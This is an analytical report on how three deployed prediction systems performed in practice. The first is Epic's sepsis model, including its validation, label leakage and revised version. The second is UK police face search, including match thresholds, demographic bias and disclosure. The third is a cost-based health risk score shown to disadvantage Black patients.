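Wong, Otles and colleagues described their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), as the first independent test of the Epic model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

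The model's AUROC was 0.63. At Michigan Medicine's threshold of 6, it sent alerts for 18% of all stays, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

| Per 1,000 stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would therefore have to assess 181 patients to find 22 with sepsis, while another 44 would develop sepsis without an alert. These figures count only one alert per hospital stay. If staff reassessed patients every time their score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would develop within the next four hours, they would assess 109 patients for each case they found, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

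Doctors were already treating many of the 22 promptly. Across the whole study, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about 5 per 1,000 stays. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway, so both the model and the clinicians missed roughly 680. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients with sepsis who did not receive timely antibiotics, the group that most needed a warning.

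### Patient mix and the definition of sepsis

The hospitals that supplied Epic's data may have had different patients from Michigan's. A model that easily separates sick from healthy people in a community hospital may perform worse in a referral centre, where many patients without sepsis also have a fast pulse and abnormal blood results. The best evidence that location matters comes from a later study, Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which ran the original model at four health systems. The study used the same definition of sepsis and the same method at each, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

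The formula was the same everywhere, so the variation must come from differences in the hospitals' patients, how staff treated them and what staff recorded. This is distribution shift, which only external validation could have revealed. Researchers who studied more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals also linked the model's performance to differences between hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Even an accurate average across the three development sites would not have reliably predicted the model's performance at a fourth hospital.

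Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, explained that Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable proxy for the illness. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, also used billing codes when they tested the model on 8,206 stays at five hospitals in Colorado. They found sepsis in 18% of stays, well over twice Michigan's share, and an AUROC of 0.73. At a threshold of 5, sensitivity was 66% and PPV was 44%. Much of that PPV came from the high base rate, since the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have given a PPV of about 20% at Michigan's base rate.

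Comparing Colorado with Michigan mixes the effect of the sepsis definition with the effect of having different patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the definition by evaluating Epic's revised model on the same 198,494 encounters under three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.94 under the definition used in US hospital quality reporting. These differences may not carry over exactly to the original model, but the spread of 0.09 is large compared with the gap of 0.13 between Michigan's result and the bottom of Epic's range.

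### Scores that arrive after the doctor has acted

Billing codes do not record when sepsis began, so a developer who relies on them needs another event to mark the onset. Epic used the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

Which scores evaluators count can greatly change the results. The model produces dozens of scores during a stay, and evaluators usually take the highest one before some cut-off time. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) changed only the cut-off time. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and the hospital's usual alert threshold, a score of 6.

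| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before both the criteria and the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which measures a chemical that often rises in sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Before the first order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% was practically the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage gave a nurse no more information than the fact that the patient was in the hospital.

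The AUROC of 0.87 in the top row comes from the same model and patients as the 0.47, and is higher than any figure on Epic's information sheet. It is useless for judging early warnings because it counts high scores given after sepsis has set in. Kamran and colleagues did not reproduce Epic's own test, so their results show how much the choice of time window can change the AUROC, but not how much it contributed to Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83.

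One explanation for the fall in performance is that the model's inputs reflect clinicians' judgement. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the model raises the patient's score because antibiotic orders are among its inputs. Staff then receive an alert about a patient the doctor already suspected of having sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, and it can make a model look accurate on old records even if it never identifies a patient whom staff have overlooked.

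Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. The record also contains less information of any kind early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. When they excluded predictions made after the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this rough measure, a little over half of Epic's drop reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest may come from inputs that depend on clinicians. An order is also an imperfect sign of suspicion, since doctors may request a lactate test for other reasons.

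Five years earlier, Bennett and colleagues had reported that the model reached its threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. They suggested that this was partly because the hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments. A careful buyer could still have concluded from this figure that many alerts would come too late to be useful, which they could not have learned from the AUROC or the PPV.

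### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It told Jercich, for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. Epic also said they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and be more appropriate for ward doctors and nurses.

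The point about thresholds is correct in general and relevant to the 159 false alarms per 1,000 stays. But Michigan Medicine's threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds missed at 6. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on a threshold. The argument about tuning is hard to assess. Dutta and colleagues describe the original model's weights as fixed, so tuning presumably meant choosing the threshold and who received the alerts, neither of which improves the ranking of patients.

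Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". This could be a real benefit, since late treatment of sepsis can be fatal. But about 38 patients would have had alerts for each of the 183, and whether the benefit justifies the extra work depends on how many staff are free to respond. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which uses Epic scores from 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals, argues that thresholds set without regard to staff capacity are suboptimal. It also finds that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can do less good in practice than one with a lower AUROC.

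Epic's case would be stronger if patients did better when hospitals used the model. The company cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In a 2023 before-and-after study by Cull and others, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues consider the 2023 study highly prone to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the mortality rate even if treatment did not improve.

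Singh said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. If he is right, a buyer could have anticipated much of the gap by reading how Epic had defined its target.

### What a reporting guideline would have required

TRIPOD+AI, a guideline published in 2024, lists what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. They should define the outcome, including how and when they assessed it. Doing so would have drawn attention to the billing codes and to an onset time based on clinicians' actions. They should also define every input and state when staff measured it. A reader who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs would have had reason to ask whether they came before or after the prediction. For tests on new data, researchers should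 also describe how the setting, patients, outcome and inputs differ from those used in development.

Meeting these requirements would have given readers reasons to doubt the model, but would not have shown how poorly it performed. Finding that the AUROC fell to 0.47 for predictions made before the first order required a test, because readers could not have worked that out from a description of the inputs. The guideline is also written for research papers, whose editors can insist on it, and Epic's information sheet was not a research paper. A federal disclosure rule later covered this kind of software, but in 2021 a hospital had to know which questions to ask.

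### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These changes closely match the criticisms of the first version. The new model combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs, and it predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

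In an early evaluation, summarised by Dutta and colleagues, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, compared with 0.77 for the original model. Three evaluations in 2026 also covered patients admitted to hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and Dutta and colleagues studied Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area.

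| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 0.89 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts | 3.3% | 0.86 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

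The new model did better than the old one at every site and threshold when Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new model, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, were also much closer to what outsiders found than its figures for the old one had been. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from local training. All four health systems in that study had trained the model on their own patients, but Tufts, which had not, got an AUROC in the same range.

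Copying another hospital's threshold is risky because the same threshold can catch a different share of cases. In the table, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37. A threshold of 25, which Epic recommended as a starting point for evaluation, would catch less than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

Most alerts are still false. At Michigan, the new model's error rates imply about 188 patients with alerts per 1,000 encounters, of whom 25 would have sepsis. The alert burden is similar to that of the original in 2021, though the new model catches a much larger share of cases. (The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different groups of patients, so the comparison is approximate.)

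The 60% sensitivity was also calculated without some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of cases. That share could be lower at a hospital that processes blood tests slowly.

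A single threshold also performs differently across patient groups. At Tufts, the false positive rate at a threshold of 25 was less than 1% for patients under 34 but 32% for those over 69. Sensitivity was 35% in the younger group and 67% in the older one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no sign of a separate effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity. That may be reassuring about bias, but a nurse on a ward for older patients will still see far more false alarms than the hospital's average suggests.

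The new model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. The results from Mass General Brigham are less consistent. Dutta and colleagues report no significant decline before clinicians recognised sepsis, and their figures for antibiotics and blood cultures support this under Sepsis-3. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC under that definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

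The target also still depends on clinicians' judgement. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treats is recorded as a non-case. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it may help create the case it predicted. This could have inflated the results at the four systems where the alerts were live, although sepsis rates there did not change after the new model was introduced. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, the model ran but staff could not see its scores.

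Tuttle and colleagues question the usual practice of judging a whole stay by its highest score. Patients without sepsis at Tufts had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while those with sepsis stayed for nearly a week. When they checked hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Other researchers found higher AUROCs for individual predictions, with 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours at the four systems. The difference may be partly because Tufts had not trained the model locally, and partly because Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour after admission. Measured that way, the model's performance is not raised by sepsis being more common soon after arrival.

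A correct alert may still come too late. The median alert came 3.4 hours before the onset of sepsis at Mass General Brigham and two hours before it at Tufts. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the onset defined by Sepsis-3.

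## Police face search in the United Kingdom: the match threshold

British police have had much better evidence about their face search software than hospitals had about Epic's sepsis model. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the police software and reported error rates for each ethnic group at five thresholds. But police chiefs knew that the software was biased more than a year before the public did. When the results came out, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, refused to say which threshold the police were using.

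### From a probe image to a list of candidates

The Police National Database combines the records of all 43 police forces in England and Wales with those of Scotland, Northern Ireland and several national agencies. It holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test, officers search these images by face about 25,000 times a month, using software from the company Cognitec.

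A search starts with a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify. It might come from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media. The software compares the probe with the custody images and gives each comparison a similarity score. It discards every image that scores below the threshold and gives the officer a list of the remaining candidates, with the most similar face first. If no image reaches the threshold, the list is empty.

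The threshold allows a search to return an empty list. Some face in the database will always be the most similar to the probe, even if police have never arrested the person in the picture. Without a threshold, the software would return that face and many others every time.

A trained operator then compares the faces by eye. If the operator thinks one of them matches, an investigating officer checks it again and looks for other evidence. The Home Office says that police treat a match as intelligence, never as proof, and that the algorithm makes no decisions. (Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people, is a separate system.)

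### What NPL measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives two rates, because a search can go wrong in different ways depending on whether the person is in the database. Among searches for people who are in the database, the true positive identification rate is the share that return the right person, which corresponds to sensitivity. Among searches for people who are not in the database, the false positive identification rate is the share that return anyone.

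Unlike an ordinary false positive rate, the second rate counts searches rather than people. One false positive search can put many strangers on the list, and NPL allowed up to 200. The rate also depends on the size of the database, since each extra photograph is another chance of a false match.

NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It mixed their custody-style portraits with about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, chosen so that Asian, Black and white men and women appeared in equal numbers. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portraits were not.

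| Threshold | Person present: found | Person absent: false match | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about seven more of every 100 people who are in the database, and adds about three false matches per 100 searches for people who are not. Many detectives would accept that tradeoff. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than one more person per 100 and adds 30 false matches per 100 such searches, so a threshold below 0.80 has little benefit with photographs like these.

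NPL examined differences between groups at a threshold of 0.90 for missed matches and 0.80 for false matches. The groups in this table describe the person in the probe image.

| Group | Found at 0.90 | False match at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 5.5% |
| White | 91.3% | 0.04% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% |
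| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. At 0.80, it found at least 98.6% of every ethnic group, but false matches were far more common for Black and Asian people than for white people. They were also more common for women (3.8%) than for men (1.5%), and for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). All of these differences were statistically significant. Nearly all the false matches for Black people came from searches for women.

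The often-repeated claim that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women compares rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. The gap is real, but the ratio is very imprecise. The standard error for white women is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all their false matches came from one volunteer. The rate for Black women is based on 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

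The small sample also makes it easier for a system to count as fair. NPL treats a system as equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people affected. A small test is less likely to show that a variation is statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but NPL judged the differences at that threshold too small to assess as significant.

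### Who appears on the list

The people directly affected by a false match are those in the database, who may become suspects because they resemble the person in the probe image. NPL therefore also counted who came up as the top candidate in searches for people who were not in the database.

With equal numbers of probes from each group and no threshold, the top candidates were spread fairly evenly, from 13% white men to 20% Black women. With a threshold of 0.70, only about a third of the searches returned anyone, but 37% of the top candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. The threshold reduced false matches for every group but distributed the remaining ones less evenly. Without a threshold, every search for an absent person would return a list of strangers, yet that setting would look fairest if judged only by the balance between groups.

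NPL repeated the calculation with probes in proportion to police arrests, and the share of Black women among the top candidates fell from 37% to 9%. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. This comparison supports that conclusion, but the bias remains. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests NPL used. White men made up 69% of the arrests but only 29% of the wrongly returned top candidates.

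### Worse photographs and a database a hundred times larger

The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with faces fully visible, eyes open and about 200 pixels between the eyes. A still from a security camera may have none of these qualities. NPL notes that scores can shift with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold accordingly. A blurred picture of someone in the database would probably score lower, so at a threshold of 0.90 the search could miss far more than the 8% it missed in the test.

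A review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

The real database is also about 105 times the size of NPL's. If each extra photograph had the same independent chance of producing a false match, the rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%, and the rate of 2.7% at 0.80 would rise to about 94%. The true increase is probably smaller, since some faces are much easier to confuse than others and account for many of the errors. But finding no false matches at 0.90 among 180,000 images is weak evidence that there would be none among 19 million.

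The gap between groups could be narrower in practice. NPL's database had about 30,000 images of Black women and 30,000 of white men. If the national database resembles the arrest figures, it has roughly 190,000 images of Black women and 13 million of white men. The software mostly confuses people with others of the same group, so a search for a white man would compare his face with many more potential lookalikes than in the test. A balanced database is good for testing whether the algorithm treats groups differently, but it does not predict how often false matches will occur for each group in use.

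Some people face this risk only because police kept their photographs when they should not have. Computer Weekly reports that the Scottish commissioner put the number of unlawfully held custody images in the database at "hundreds of thousands". It also reports that a former commissioner for England and Wales estimated in 2023 that there were probably several million.

### The month of the higher threshold

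There were signs of bias well before the NPL report. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested the current algorithm in 2022, a year after its introduction. The tests showed seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

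In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an NPL review that the software was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained record the complaint that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The higher threshold lasted only until the month after it was ordered.

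The argument for the lower threshold is that an officer can check and discard a wrong candidate, while an empty list gives an investigator no lead. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about fourteen days without face search and usually minutes with it. It also describes the case of Craig Walters, who was jailed for life after he followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used face recognition on images from the bus and elsewhere, and arrested him within 48 hours. A missed match in a case like this could leave the attacker free to attack someone else.

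This is a serious argument, but the fall from 56% to 14% is weak support for it because nobody knows how many of the lost lists contained the right person. Suppose that real images were as good as the volunteers' and that the higher threshold performed like 0.90 in the NPL test, with hardly any false matches. A return rate of 14% would then mean that about 15% of searches were for people in the database. At the lower threshold, those people would account for about 15 of the 56 lists returned per 100 searches, and the other 41 would contain only false matches. If instead poor images give many true matches low scores, most of the 42 lists lost at the higher threshold could have included the right person.

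Comparing confirmed identifications before and after the change would show which is closer to the truth, but the published figures cover only possible matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. In the NPL test, the system found 97.4% of the people present at a threshold of 0.85, with very small differences between groups. The police needed to find out whether it could also do this with blurred pictures and 19 million custody images before they changed the threshold back.

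The case for the lower threshold also depends on officers rejecting wrong candidates. NPL did not test how well they do this. The task is hard because the software picks out the most similar faces from millions, and those are the strangers an officer is most likely to mistake for the suspect. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. It is not known how many people police have questioned after a false match.

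### What the Home Office published

The Home Office published the NPL report on 4 December 2025 and said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results. It stressed that trained staff review every match, and said police had reissued their training and guidance. It had also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

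The Home Office kept the threshold secret but disclosed that, at the setting police used, the software would find the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. NPL measured this rate as 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so police were probably using a threshold of 0.80 or lower. If so, "a limited set of circumstances" is misleading, because at 0.80 the higher risk applied to searches for women, Black and Asian people, and anyone under 42, who together make up a large part of the population.

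There seems to be no good reason to withhold the threshold. A suspect who knew it could not change his face to score just below it, and the test results for every setting are already public. Without the threshold, a defence lawyer cannot tell whether the false match rate for a Black woman was closer to 1% or to 70%, even in the favourable conditions of NPL's test.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only a week before it responded. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who hold forces to account locally, issued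 its own statement the same day. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires timely publication of research.

Their difficulty differed from that of Epic's customers, because the Home Office had commissioned the right test and the police understood the results well enough to act on them. But a regulator cannot question a decision to lower a threshold without knowing that the threshold matters and that someone has changed it.

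### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from Idemia, a French company. The Home Office chose it in an open competition that considered how well each bidder's software performed in tests, and plans to use it in a new national face-matching service.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and almost the same database. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. (Idemia's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's.) With any threshold between the two, the algorithm found every person and made no false matches, so the results did not differ between groups.

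At lower thresholds, false match rates differed between groups, but less than with the old software. When 2% of all searches for absent people returned a false match, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, a difference that was not statistically significant. At thresholds above the perfect range, the software missed some groups more than others. When it found 95% of people overall, it found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men.

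These results are good evidence that the new algorithm is better, but weaker evidence about how it will perform on police images, because a test with no errors cannot show where errors will begin. Poor photographs would lower the scores of true matches, and a much larger database would raise the highest score among strangers, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could shrink or disappear. If it did, police would again have to choose between losing leads and accepting false matches.

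In December 2025 the Home Office wrote that police could use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and did not mention settings. The NPL results support only the earlier wording. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected the algorithm's replacement to be in use in 2026, but forces will now be able to adopt it only from 2027.

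### The inspection

In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services published its findings from the inspection that the Home Office had requested. Officers had in some cases relied too heavily on possible matches without enough further checks, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

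The finding about over-reliance is particularly damaging to the Home Office's reply, which presented officers' checks as the main safeguard. It also shows that a report on a system needs evidence of how people actually use it, even if the report describes the intended use.

UK police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. That rate is higher than the 56% before the brief change in 2024, so police seem unlikely to have returned to the stricter setting. These figures do not show how many of the possible matches were the right person.

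In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition and to search the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. More searches produce more true matches, but also more false ones if the threshold stays the same.

*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that five forces audited by the ICO complied less well with data protection law when searching old images than when using live cameras. The ICO told forces to keep clearer records, check that their systems are accurate and reduce the risk of bias.

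### The planned law

Five bodies share oversight of police face recognition: the ICO, the inspectorate, the biometrics commissioner, the equality regulator and the police complaints body. The government considers this inefficient, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, the government announced plans to replace the current mix of rules with a single legal framework.

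The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body that would take over and expand the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would also write a statutory code of practice for police and require independent testing of the technology for bias by age, gender and race.

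Compulsory testing is welcome, but the police already had an independent test in 2024. Regulators and the public lacked prompt access to the results and to the threshold in use, and the government's announcement does not mention publishing either. The new body could do much to fix this if it could demand test results and were required to publish them.

In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans but listed several questions they leave open. These include which safeguards Parliament will put in the law and which it will leave to the code, who will decide whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced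 when he wrote on 17 November.

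## A health-care risk score that predicted cost: the choice of target

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with several long-term illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help decide who gets one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The model did not use race as a feature and predicted each patient's cost accurately, but hospitals used the score to judge how much help each patient needed.

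The paper does not name the product. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said its maker estimated that it screened 70 million people a year.

### From insurance claims to a place on the programme

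The model's features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs. Its target was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital in the study used two cut-offs. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw information from the patients' records and considered whether the patients would benefit. Patients below the 55th percentile got no review, so their doctors had no prompt to correct a score that was much too low.

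Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients at this large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Outside researchers rarely see more than a commercial product's output, but they had the scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them and the patients' health records, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient turned out to be.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same pattern. At any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

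These measurements matter because the count of conditions relies on diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) notes that whether someone is diagnosed with diabetes depends partly on how regularly they see a doctor. Black patients at this hospital made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so the count may understate how much sicker they were.

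Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure of 46.5%, which appears in the paper's abstract, is probably higher than selecting patients by illness would produce. The simulation added only Black patients, whereas selecting the sickest patients regardless of race would also have added sick white patients with low scores. It also used illnesses recorded during the year that the score was supposed to predict, and those records would not have been available when the score was calculated.

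### How an accurate score favoured healthier patients

The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient for the model to predict the same cost for both, and a hospital that ranked people by predicted cost put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

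Insurance does not remove every obstacle to care. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and planned hospital care, such as surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Comparing average spending alone would not have shown any of this. Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than white patients on average, but they had 58% more chronic conditions.

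A report on the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Even an evaluation broken down by race would have been reassuring, because it would have compared the predictions with cost, the target the developer had chosen. The industry judged such products the same way. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models, including this one, it measured how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer later said, in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, that the manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients had all missed the fault.

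### Why leaving out race did not help

The model did not use race as an input, but it still treated the races differently because of its target. It was trained to use patients' records to predict what hospitals had spent on them, and that spending already reflected unequal access to care.

Adding race back to the model would have changed little. Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than white patients with similar scores, so a model that included race would have raised their predicted costs by roughly that much, but it would still have predicted cost. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* makes the general point that estimates can be wrong for some groups, even when the model includes group membership, if the recorded outcome poorly represents the real one.

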